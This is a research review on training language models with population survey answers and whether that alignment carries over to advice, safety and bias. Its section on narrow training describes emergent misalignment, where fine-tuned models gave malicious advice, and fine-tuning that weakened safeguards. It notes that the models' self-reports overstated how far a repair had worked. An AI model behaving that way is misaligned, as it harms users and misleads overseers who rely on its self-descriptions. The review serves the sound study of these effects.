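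Naming the value worked better than the safety instruction in all three categories. Even with both, 10% to 21% of the replies got the worst possible score. The sentence naming the value also lowered the scores of the model that hadn't been trained to prize it, by 0.12 to 0.39. Choi and colleagues don't report what happens when the sentence names an unrelated value, so some of the benefit may come from any request to hold back. In three newer models without value training, the ordinary safety instruction worked better than naming the value in seven of nine comparisons.

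Before any remedy, Llama without value training was the most harmful model in all three categories, even though the value-trained models in this test were those trained to prioritize the value linked to each category. The gap for deception is negligible, but these scores show no sign that value training made Llama more likely to carry out harmful requests. Llama's high starting scores suggest that Choi and colleagues used the base version, which was not very cautious to begin with.

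### Fifteen values from ordinary conversations

Arora and colleagues studied values that show in conversation, such as empathy, honesty, curiosity and humour, along with a few undesirable ones such as deception. They took four existing datasets in which each user message comes with a better and a worse reply, and had a language model label the values in each reply. For each of 15 values, they kept the pairs where only one reply expressed it and used DPO to train a model to prefer that reply, even if it was originally the worse one. The resulting datasets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. Human readers confirmed the label in 77% of cases on average, but in only 38% for empathy.

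Researchers trained eight open-weight models of 8 to 13 billion parameters and had them write on 212 political topics. Models trained on creativity also expressed innovation, those trained on justice expressed fairness, and those trained on honesty expressed respect and transparency.

Part of this is probably because the labels overlap, since creativity and innovation are nearly the same. The models also seem to express some values regardless of the target. In models that had already received some instruction training, "understanding" is among the five most common values for 11 of the 15 targets. Training these same models on deception mostly produced text expressing transparency and accountability. Arora and colleagues count these among the contrasting values, but they also attribute the result to earlier safety training. It looks more like a failure to instil deception than a shift towards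 its opposite. In a different setting, Nie and colleagues found that ratings of untrained values changed much less than ratings of the target value.

Arora and colleagues measured safety by counting how often models refused 500 harmful instructions. Models refused more often than the original model after training on empathy, honesty, legality or privacy, and less often after training on violence or deception. Training on creativity reduced refusals the most, although creativity sounds harmless. This may be because a model trained to be creative treats a harmful request as a writing task, but Arora and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

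They also measured human-like behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings or a body. Every value made the models express more empathy and validate the user's feelings and opinions more, but claims to have desires became rarer. A more validating model could be a worse adviser for the woman in Lagos. If she writes that she is leaning towards the job, it may tell her that is the right choice, and if her parents write that they want her to stay, it may tell them they are right.

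Arora and colleagues show the changes in refusals and human-like language only in charts, so their exact size is hard to state. More seriously, these results combine training with a prompt that tells the model to express the value. In the three fully instruction-tuned models, the target value appeared in about 3% of texts originally and about 4% after training alone. It appeared in 16% to 54% with the prompt alone and 22% to 56% with both, so most of the expressed value came from the prompt. The prompt may also account for most of the change in refusals, because a system prompt that asks for respect for the law could easily make a model more cautious without any training.

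### Why the two studies differ on safety

The two teams measured different things, so their findings conflict less than the summaries suggest. Choi and colleagues found more toxic continuations of toxic sentences, while Arora and colleagues found more refusals of harmful requests. Choi and colleagues also tested harmful requests, and value training didn't increase harm in the tests where they reported the untrained model's score.

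The values also differ. Schwartz values include power and pleasure, which can conflict with other people's interests, while honesty and empathy are closer to what developers already train assistants to show. There is no reason to expect an average over 154 mostly lopsided profiles to be as good as an average over traits chosen partly because they are desirable.

The training text probably matters at least as much. Choi and colleagues used arguments about social issues, whereas two of the four datasets that Arora and colleagues used contain examples meant to teach harmlessness. In those two datasets, a reply that expresses respect for the law is often a refusal to help someone break it, so learning to prefer such replies is close to ordinary safety training.

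Only Choi and colleagues compared value training with training on unrelated data. Arora and colleagues compared each trained model with the original model, so some of any change they found could be a general effect of more DPO training. Such an effect can't explain why training on honesty raised refusals and training on creativity lowered them, since both used the same procedure, though with different prompts and amounts of data.

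### From value profiles to populations

A population's survey answers are likely to have weaker effects than the profiles of Choi and colleagues. Their regression treats harm $H$ as a sum of separate contributions from the ten values $v_i$, so the predicted difference between models trained on countries $A$ and $B$ is

$$H_A-H_B=\sum_i b_i\,(v_i^A-v_i^B),$$

where $b_i$ is the effect of one extra point on value $i$. An artificial profile can differ from another by five points on hedonism. If the averages of two countries differ by half a point (an invented figure), hedonism contributes a tenth as much. Averages are usually closer together than lopsided individuals are, so even if all the links were real, the difference between a Nigerian and a German model could be small.

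This estimate only covers differences between populations, because any harm from the form of the training would affect both models equally. If learning to write arguments caused the toxicity, training a model to predict shares of answers, as Cao and colleagues did, should avoid it. Adding arguments or stories to the survey data might improve transfer, but it could also bring back the toxicity. Arora and colleagues' results carry over even less directly, because survey data don't show how a good reply to a user should sound.

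### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its safeguards even when the data look benign and the user means no harm. A survey-tuned chatbot could therefore refuse less often even if nothing in the survey encouraged harm. This risk is part of why the comparison with other datasets is so important. Choi and colleagues used a base model, which is a poor test of this risk, while Cao and colleagues started mostly from instruction-trained models but tested only survey prediction.

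In 2025, Betley and colleagues drew attention to an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models then also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced the same effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, using either 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions or 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They then asked the models 320 provocative questions, sampled ten replies to each and kept the most harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of these replies averaged 0.07 before fine-tuning, 0.39 after the insecure code and 0.71 after the wrong trivia.

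Further training on correct answers to the same questions lowered the trivia models' average score to 0.43. The largest model improved most, from 0.80 to 0.18. When asked what they would prefer to do, the trivia models chose the harmful option 92% of the time before this repair and 9% afterwards. Vaugrante and colleagues stress that the models' descriptions of themselves track their behaviour, and the correlation across all 15 models is high. But after the repair, the stated preferences had almost returned to normal while the average model was still far more harmful than before the original fine-tuning, so a developer who checked only the questionnaire would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

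These results mean that one can't infer the direction or size of a side effect from the subject of the training data. They don't imply that survey fine-tuning will produce a malicious model, since survey answers are not errors or sabotage. But training on some survey answers might carry a similar risk, for example training a model to say in the first person that a man is sometimes justified in beating his wife. Training it to predict that some people give this answer seems safer, but that is a guess.

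Such effects may spread because models don't keep different kinds of "good" apart. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate the grammar of 68 sentences that varied independently in grammar and morality. Human ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but in Qwen 2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. Its ratings of an object's worth followed the morality of the act described nearby more closely than the object's price. The largest commercial models mostly kept grammar and morality apart, but some smaller commercial ones mixed up morality and price.

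Cho and colleagues then identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to morality and reversed it while the model made its ratings. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, so the moral signal had been interfering with them. They suggest that emergent misalignment spreads because a model represents different kinds of value in similar ways even before fine-tuning. They did not fine-tune any models, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, training a model to reject one value could also shift its judgements of things that the survey never mentioned.

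### Value training that reduced harm

Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, offer a partial counterexample. They paired controversial topics with personas based on Schwartz values, such as someone with strong religious convictions, and had GPT-4.1 revise the topics and personas until GPT-4o-mini wrote something harmful. A language model rewrote the harmful replies to follow UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, which include human rights and respect for diversity. The researchers trained five open-weight models on the rewritten replies. The scores run from 0 to 1:

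| Model | Harm, untrained, no persona | Harm, untrained, with persona | Harm, trained, with persona | Faithfulness to persona, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.113 | 0.619 | 0.369 | 0.809, 0.728 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.078 | 0.647 | 0.394 | 0.816, 0.769 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.051 | 0.574 | 0.251 | 0.789, 0.671 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.035 | 0.420 | 0.268 | 0.639, 0.649 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.026 | 0.616 | 0.245 | 0.842, 0.635 |

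Training reduced harm in every model, and the models still followed the personas fairly well. The two Gemma models also improved on a test without personas. Their average toxicity on toxic prompts from the collection that Choi and colleagues used fell by about a fifth, though it was only about 0.005 before training.

So value training need not make a model less safe. But this was a form of safety training, because the training data were replies from which a language model had tried to remove the harm. The training used no survey answers, and the principles came from an international organisation rather than from a count of what people believe. Shen and colleagues also did not compare it with training on unrelated replies. Choi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca cut toxicity by more than two thirds, although it was not meant to teach values, so the small drop in the Gemma models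 is weak evidence that the models generalised from the principles themselves.

Personas built on power and tradition produced harmful replies most reliably, while those built on universalism and self-direction did so less often. This partly contradicts Choi and colleagues, who linked universalism to deception and self-direction to sexual content. The scoring criteria may explain some of the difference. Shen and colleagues, whose judges scored replies against the UNESCO principles, acknowledge that critics could see these principles as reflecting liberal democratic commitments that not every culture shares. A reply that argues from religious tradition against same-sex marriage could therefore count as harmful even where most people surveyed would agree with it.

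## Whether matching a population's answers counts as alignment

Suppose the transfer view is right and transfer is complete, so a model trained on a population's survey answers expresses the same views, in the same proportions, in everything it writes. If alignment means matching the population's distribution of views, that model is aligned by definition. It might still be a bad assistant, and people who agree about every experiment so far could disagree about whether to build it.

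### One survey, three models

Take an invented population in which 30% of people say they would not want neighbours of another race, and 55% say that adult children should follow their parents' wishes about where to work. A developer could build at least three models from these answers:

| Model | Neighbours of another race (70–30) | Parents' wishes about work (55–45) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Reports that 30% object | Reports that 55% agree |
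| Proportional assistant | Voices the objection in 3 conversations out of 10 | Sides with the parents in 5 or 6 out of 10 |
| Majority assistant | Never voices the objection | Always sides with the parents |

The predictor is the least troubling. A journalist may need the figure of 30%, and reporting a prejudice doesn't endorse it. The proportional assistant would express the prejudice in about 300,000 of a million conversations on the subject. The majority assistant would never express it, but only because the people who object are a minority here. If 60% objected, it would express the prejudice every time. On the question about parents, the majority assistant leaves out the views of 45% of the population.

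Answering in proportion also serves the population better than it serves any one user. For a random member of the population, the chance that the proportional assistant's answer matches her view is $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ on the first question and $0.55^2+0.45^2\approx 0.51$ on the second. The majority assistant's answer matches more often on both, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.55. If the woman in Lagos asked the proportional assistant twice whether to turn down the job, its two answers would conflict about half the time.

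### The case for matching a population

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a group $G$ if it is as likely to give each response as the group is:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)=P_G(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every response } y \text{ to the prompt } x.$$

Most of the uses they list are simulations, such as piloting a survey before giving it to people. But they also argue that AI systems in general should reflect the diversity of human values, and that in many cases developers should try to increase pluralism as well as measure it.

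One argument for matching a population's answers is legitimacy. An assistant that answers contested questions will express somebody's values, and at present a few companies decide whose values those are. A random sample gives every adult the same weight, and outsiders can check a model against the published answers. A company's private instructions to the people who rate its model's replies have neither advantage.

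Those raters are also unrepresentative. Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHA*, describe them as mostly young, liberal, well educated and not religious. Sorensen and colleagues add that training on human feedback usually fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise. They compared several models before and after such training on questions from the WVS and Pew, using a distance on which 0 is a perfect match. The distance from Americans' answers grew from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. Sorensen and colleagues take this as initial support for the hypothesis that current alignment methods can make models less pluralistic in this sense. (Some of the difference may be an artefact, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models tend towards an even split whatever the question.)

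If alignment means matching the distribution of a population's answers, ordinary alignment training makes models less aligned. Supporters of matching would blame the training, but it could equally be that matching is the wrong standard for an assistant.

### The case against

The main objection is that what people answer is not the same as what ought to be done. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, reports the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between the normative problem of which values a system's behaviour ought to follow and the technical problem of how to make it follow them. Survey data alone don't solve the normative problem. Getting from "30% object to neighbours of another race" to "the assistant should voice this objection three times in ten" requires the premise that an assistant ought to express views as often as people hold them. No respondent agreed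 to that premise, and many would presumably reject it. The objection applies to distributional pluralism because it is, as *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accurately calls it, a "descriptive approach".

Surveys record people's opinions about the world, but a developer needs to know how people want an assistant to behave, which can be quite different. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read requests to a chatbot and rated possible criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10. One user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants on balance wanted the reply to give the pros and cons, with evidence from real pilots, so that the user could reach their own conclusion. Another user is a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants a legal way to avoid hiring them. The top criteria for that reply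 included challenging the stereotype and warning the manager about the law. A poll on basic income or on women as leaders wouldn't have revealed these preferences, since someone can strongly support a basic income and still want a chatbot to give both sides.

People still disagree when asked about a model's replies. On the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, under one criterion the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and under another it should explain the Islamic context. Both criteria had positive average ratings.

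Finally, users may want information or reasons rather than a sampled opinion. Sorensen and colleagues describe two other kinds of pluralism that suit this better. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, and a *steerably pluralistic* one takes on a specified perspective. They suggest using Overton pluralism for advice, because current models often give confident but inconsistent advice that sways people's judgement. An Overton-pluralistic model would tell the woman in Lagos why some people in her position stay near their parents, why others leave, and what might help her decide. She could also ask a steerable model for advice from the perspective of someone who puts family first. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to give Overton-pluralistic answers.

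### Replies on both sides

Supporters of matching can reply that a model needn't voice every opinion it has learned. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a proportional model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and suggest limiting it to a window of reasonable answers. If $R$ is the set of reasonable answers, the filtered model gives each answer in $R$ the share

$$P'(y)=\frac{P(y)}{\sum_{y'\in R}P(y')}$$

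and never gives the others. With the objection to neighbours of another race filtered out, the remaining answer has a share of 100%. The filter has settled the question and the survey has contributed nothing.

The survey can't determine which answers to exclude either. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", and 30% arguably meets that standard. They allow for extra restrictions, for example on grounds of safety, but whoever sets those restrictions makes the moral judgement that matching was supposed to spare the developer. An Overton-pluralistic model requires the same judgement, and if the developer misjudges which answers are reasonable, the model may present a fringe view as one side of a balanced debate.

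This also helps the supporters, because a critic who wants the assistant to do what is right must say who decides what that is. Huang, Liao and colleagues report in their work on public input that Gabriel thinks developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, rather than look for the true moral theory and program it into machines. His answer lends some support to consulting the public, though it calls for asking people about principles and not just about their neighbours.

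*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of whose judgements define success from the question of how a model should respond when those people disagree. This distinction eases much of the dispute. One can accept that a representative sample of people should define success and still reject the idea that a model should answer by picking opinions at random from that sample. On that view, a model whose survey training transferred completely would simulate the population well but give poor advice. This seems right for most uses of AI assistants.

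A population can also judge the assistant's replies instead of supplying its opinions. Sorensen and colleagues propose a jury of $n$ people in which juror $i$ gives a reply the score $j_i$, and a formula combines the scores:

$$w_\alpha=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} j_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary average, at $\alpha=1$ it is the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ grows the result depends more on the least satisfied juror. Suppose seven jurors give a blunt reply 10 and three give it 1, while a more careful reply gets 8 from the seven and 5 from the three. The blunt reply has the higher average, 7.3 to 7.1, but the careful one has the higher geometric mean, about 7.0 to 5.0. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means deciding how much a majority's satisfaction can make up for a minority's displeasure, which can't be determined from the jurors' scores.

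### Values inferred from advertisements

Several teams have trained models on public input other than survey answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), tried to capture public values from advertisements. They collected about 1.5 million ads from Meta's public library, which gives the age, sex and region of each ad's audience, and built 50 million training examples from them. In some examples, the model predicts which group an ad appeals to most. In others, it writes an ad for a given group or rewrites a weak ad to make it more persuasive.

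To justify this, they cite Fazio and Zanna's 1981 chapter, which Li and colleagues also cite for the link between attitudes and behaviour. They found that groups with similar ad audiences tend to give similar answers to Pew's surveys, with a correlation of 0.87 for pairs of regions and 0.65 for pairs of groups defined by age and sex. But they corrected the ad data only for the size of each group, so an ad that reached mostly young women may reflect the advertiser's targeting rather than what young women value.

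The tests in the main paper all concern opinions or cultural knowledge. For Llama 2 13B, the match with the American public on Santurkar and colleagues' questions rose from 84.3 for the chat version to 89.4. On a test of cultural inferences, the score for Indian judgements rose from 61.7 to 66.4. Scores on descriptions of customs from Reddit and TikTok hardly changed. These results concern transfer in the opposite direction, from other data to survey answers, and show that a model can match surveys better without training on them.

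Bhattacharyya and colleagues open their paper with examples of unequal treatment, including a finding that chatbots advised women and minorities to ask for much lower salaries than equally qualified white men. None of the tests in the main paper checks whether their training changes such advice. Much of the training also teaches the model to persuade particular groups. A higher score for matching those groups' opinions wouldn't show whether the model had become more manipulative.

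### A simulated citizen assembly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizen assembly, in which people chosen by lot deliberate on a public question. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six Americans in place of real citizens, with profiles drawn from census data and a party affiliation assigned at random, and each voted for option A or B. The six did not discuss the question, so the procedure is closer to a very small simulated poll than to a citizen assembly.

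Six is a small sample. If 30% of Americans held some view, about 12% of random samples of six would include nobody who held it. The instructions also told the simulated Democrats to avoid far-left views and the simulated Republicans to avoid moderate ones, so the researchers' wording partly determined where the political middle lay.

The training is much like survey fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B learned to match the share of votes for each option on 10,196 questions about which of two outcomes is preferable, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The loss was cross-entropy plus a term that penalised changes in the model's internal activity on ordinary requests. This added term protects the model's general abilities, but it should also limit transfer, much as mixing in ordinary conversations did in the toy model with $w$ and $u$.

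On 2,550 new questions of the same form, agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Mazeika and colleagues also say that the model's political bias visibly decreased, based on a plot of its policy preferences. Those preferences come from forced choices like those in the training, so the plot doesn't show that the slant of the model's writing changed.

One test did use free text, with questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. It measures how often the model names the option it ranks highest in forced choices. That share fell from 36.6% to 30.0% after training. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as mostly preserved and see evidence of "significant generalization" in their results overall. But the test doesn't show whether the free answers moved towards the assembly's preferences. One would expect a drop if training changed the forced choices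 more than the free text.

### Asking the public for rules

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults how an AI should behave. The sample was representative in age, sex, income and region, except that the researchers screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements on Polis, an online deliberation platform, and cast 38,252 votes to agree, disagree or pass. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant and hateful statements, which left 275.

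To choose among these, they let software sort the participants into two opinion groups by their votes and gave each statement $s$ the score

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s),$$

the product of the support in each group $g$. Like the geometric mean in the jury formula, it punishes low support in any one group. Suppose 90% of a group of 700 people and 40% of a group of 300 back a rule. It has 75% support overall but a score of only 0.36. The cut-off was 0.723, or roughly 85% support in both groups. The researchers set it there so that the result would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as the constitution that Anthropic had written for its Claude models.

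*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The product answers part of the objection, because it stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one. But it does this by giving each group something like a veto, and a rule that matters enormously to a few people still fails. In the invented population, the 30% who object to neighbours of another race couldn't get a rule favouring their view into the constitution, but if they formed their own opinion group, they could keep out a rule against racist remarks.

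Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. In this method, a model compares pairs of replies by a principle from the constitution, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. About half the ideas in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's, but the public one puts more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

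The two models scored almost the same on knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school maths (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. On BBQ, the test for stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories. Yet on questions from Pew's polls, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give a political opinion. If so, its answers were less like Americans' because it was impartial, as Americans had asked.

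A closer survey match can therefore come with more stereotyping, and a developer who chose between these two models by distributional match would have picked the more biased one. Reluctance to take sides may partly explain both results, since BBQ rewards a model for answering that it can't tell. But that reluctance can't explain everything about the public model, which was more willing than the other to answer factual questions about controversies, such as whether the moon landing was fake.

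The experiment was limited. It used one model for each constitution and compared the two constitutions with each other, not with a model trained without public input or on survey data. The difference in raters' harm scores was barely significant, and the paper labels the scores so inconsistently that it is hard to tell which model was safer. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the models followed their principles, and *C3AI* (2025) described that question as open a year later. The constitution also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which involve the hardest moral choices.

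### Public views on OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public preferences with the Model Spec, the company's existing written description of how its models should behave, to find where they disagree. The participants were the roughly 1,000 people behind the *CoVal* criteria. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

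The participants and the reasoning model agreed about 80% of the time on average, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the participants agreed with one another. The model had also learned from human preference data, which may have shifted its reading of the Spec towards what people like.

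Researchers or a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec where people disagreed with it. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not report how the changes affected a trained model, so this work doesn't show whether such public input reduces bias or improves advice.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the final say. Participants judged single replies, and someone who is happy with one politically persuasive answer may not have considered the effect of millions of them. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. It learned what a sample of the public prefers, then decided for itself which of those preferences should count.

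## Tests that would show broader alignment

Nobody has properly tested whether survey fine-tuning improves the advice a model gives, but researchers could do so with existing tools. They would start from an instruction-tuned model, because that is the kind people use and because it has safety training that fine-tuning could remove. They would train one copy on Nigerian answers to the World Values Survey and another on German answers to the same questions, with identical settings, and then ask both copies for advice.

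Whether a negative result is informative depends on a few training choices. A model trained on a single rigid template can easily limit what it learns to surveys, so the wording should vary, and half the prompts shouldn't name a country. The team should also avoid DPO, which can remove disagreement within a country. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning to train four models on individual answers from three large surveys, including the WVS. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four gave answers about as varied as people's on all three surveys. Ziaei saw a small loss of spread with similar training, so the team should check dispersion retention before going further.

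Each kind of training needs several runs, perhaps five, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. It also needs testing on at least three models, since Nie and colleagues found such different effects in Falcon, Llama and Qwen. Running this many tests is practical because small adapters can train in minutes.

### From new questions to lasting changes

The claims that people make about survey fine-tuning need different amounts of evidence. Here they run from weakest to strongest:

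| Claim about the trained model | Test | What a success would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts answers to new questions | Held-out questions on topics absent from training | It may have learned this questionnaire's style |
| It predicts answers to a new survey | A questionnaire from another organisation | It may have learned only how people answer surveys |
| It expresses the same values in another format | Ratings of replies to real user messages | It may still treat the task as a questionnaire |
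| It gives different advice | Written replies to personal dilemmas, with no country named | It may not act on what it recommends |
| It acts differently | Tasks with many steps, such as planning a move within a budget | Later training may erase the change |
| The change lasts | The advice and action tests again, after further ordinary training | The change may not be an improvement |

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides an existing test for the third claim. Its items come from real exchanges between users and models. People rated how closely each item resembled their own thoughts, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the same people's scores on a values questionnaire, rather than relying on annotators to guess which value an item measures. For example, an item counts as a measure of security only if people who value security tend to identify with it.

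The advice test leaves out the country because, if the woman in Lagos mentions Nigeria, a model can draw on what it knows about Nigerians without having changed in any other way. If she doesn't mention it, the Nigerian and German copies should differ only if the training changed their general behaviour. A developer would also want to know how the copies respond when she does mention Nigeria, since many people name their country when they write, but that tests usefulness more than transfer.

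In the action test, the model might book viewings, write to relatives and divide a salary between rent and money for the parents. The team would score how it divided the money and, separately, whether it finished the task. Without the second score, a less capable model could be mistaken for one with different values, which may have happened to Falcon in the text games that Nie and colleagues used.

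The last test would check whether the change lasts through further training, since developers rarely stop after one round. The team would merge the adapter into the model, train the merged model on ordinary requests and safety examples, and repeat the tests. If the change disappeared, a developer could still do the survey training last, but would have to redo it after every update.

### What to compare the trained copies with

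Suppose the team counts how often a reply recommends following the parents' wishes. These percentages are invented:

| Model | Replies that side with the parents | Explanation that the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 30% | None (starting point) |
| Trained on unrelated data of equal size | 31% | Any fine-tuning has this effect |
| Trained on shuffled Nigerian answers | 33% | Practice with the survey format |
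| Trained on German answers | 35% | General patterns in how people answer surveys |
| Trained on Nigerian answers | 40% | |
| Untouched, with a Nigerian persona prompt | 44% | The model already knew enough |

The Nigerian copy is 10 points above the untouched model, but the German copy is also 5 points above it, so only 5 of those 10 points depend on whose answers the model learned. In this example, a developer who only wanted more weight on parents' wishes would do better with the prompt, which requires no training.

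To shuffle the answers, the team would swap the options' labels in the training data. If 60% of Nigerians called something very important, the shuffled data might have 60% calling it not very important. A copy of the model trained on this data sees the same format and the same spread of answers, but it learns false opinions. Those opinions could also affect its advice, so each of the five runs should use a different shuffle to make their effects roughly cancel out.

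The German copy is a useful comparison only where Germans and Nigerians disagree. The team should first measure how much the two countries' real answers differ, then write dilemmas about the values on which they differ most.

Even with the same number of examples, the unrelated data could change the model much more than the survey data. A survey answer trains the model on a single token, while a conversation summary trains it on dozens or hundreds. The team should match the number of training steps and report how far the weights moved in each copy.

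The two survey tests can also use a comparison that takes even less computation. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo divided a small model's raw scores by one fixed number, the temperature, to spread out its probabilities. The average distance to the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.17, compared with 0.13 on new questions after fine-tuning. So more than half of the improvement required no training on people's opinions.

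Nie et al. and Adilazuarda et al. trained some of these comparison models. Cao et al. changed the country and option order only in the test prompts.

### Slant in writing

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is the most realistic test of slant in what models write. It takes 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from 1.77 million opening messages that real users sent to chatbots, and it keeps the users' typing errors. Combining each template with a neutral, a positive and a negative wording of each issue gives about 2.49 million prompts. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, labels each response as a refusal or rates it on a five-point scale from only positive to only negative about the issue.

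A model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of the texts it writes from neutrally worded prompts get the same label. All eight models that Röttger and colleagues tested in late 2024 had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues, though that stance was often neutral. They also compared the texts with the views of American voters on 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them.

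The team could run the neutral prompts on every copy and see whether the labels shift. A shift would be harder to interpret, because a consistent stance against domestic violence isn't a fault, and a model that moves towards the average Nigerian view on abortion has a different slant that may be no smaller. The voter data come from volunteers on a website, and the prompts are all in English, so a Nigerian study would need its own issues and opinion data.

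The labels are also coarse. The classifier scored 0.77 out of 1 against human labels, and most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly" positive or negative. It almost never mistook support for opposition, so it can detect a reversal. But survey training would more plausibly change emphasis, which the classifier is worst at detecting.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a different standard, that a model should treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. A team can apply this standard without knowing public opinion, so it suits testing whether a model has become less slanted. *IssueBench* is better suited to showing which direction a model moved in.

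### Stereotypes

*BBQ* (2021) has 58,492 items, which its developers generated from templates they wrote by hand, each based on a documented stereotype. On the ambiguous items, where the right answer is that one can't tell, the usual bias score is

$$s=100\,(1-a)(2b-1),$$

where $a$ is the share of right answers and $b$ is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. If a model answers "can't tell" on 80 of 100 items and follows the stereotype on 15 of the other 20, its score is $100\times0.2\times0.5=10$.

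A model that picks among the three options at random has $b=0.5$ and gets a bias score of 0, which looks like perfect fairness. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) calls this problem in small models "vacuous neutrality". It could easily mislead someone testing a survey-tuned model, because the training teaches the model to spread its probability over lettered options, and its bias score might fall only because its answers had become more random. The team should therefore report accuracy on both the ambiguous and the answerable items, and compare the results with those of the copy trained on shuffled answers.

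This may already have affected published results. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran BBQ on eleven open-weight models and write that base models are more biased than instruction-tuned ones. On the ambiguous items, this is true of Qwen3 8B (12.0 for base and 4.3 for tuned), but Mistral 7B shows the opposite (2.2 and 11.9). The base Mistral may simply guess more.

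Weeber and colleagues also show that measured bias depends heavily on the test. They gave the models descriptions of people with several randomly varied traits and asked for judgements, such as how likely a landlord would be to invite the person to view a home. German participants rated trans women lower than men who aren't trans. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly higher, yet the same model followed stereotypes about gender identity on BBQ. When continuing sentences from Wikipedia in a third test, the models wrote toxic text more often about African Americans than about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "trans" trigger the polite behaviour that models learn in later training.

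A single stereotype test is therefore not enough. The team should combine BBQ with a free-text test and with requests that differ only in a name, so that the prompt never labels the group. They would also need to test for stereotypes that exist in Nigeria. *BharatBBQ* (2025) does this for India, and its scoring separates stereotyping from a preference for one group's name. Picking the same group whether the question is about something bad or something harmless isn't evidence of a stereotype.

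### Refusals, flattery and knowledge

To test refusals, the team could use AdvBench, the set of 500 harmful instructions in Arora and colleagues' study. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needs a matching set of harmless requests. Anthropic's safety report on a 2026 model includes tests with both kinds of request.

To test for flattery, the team could write every dilemma twice with the same facts, once from the daughter's side and once from the parents'. A flattering model would side with whoever is writing instead of favouring the same outcome both times. Using both versions would also keep flattery from distorting the main result, because a more agreeable model might seem to respect parents more if most of the dilemmas came from parents.

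MMLU is the usual knowledge test, but its questions have lettered answers, as survey questions do. Jo's survey-tuned model gave less certain answers on MMLU and did worse in almost every subject shown. Jo suspects that training on answer letters confused the model about the letters, in which case it may have lost little knowledge. Having the model answer some of the questions in free text would show whether this is true.

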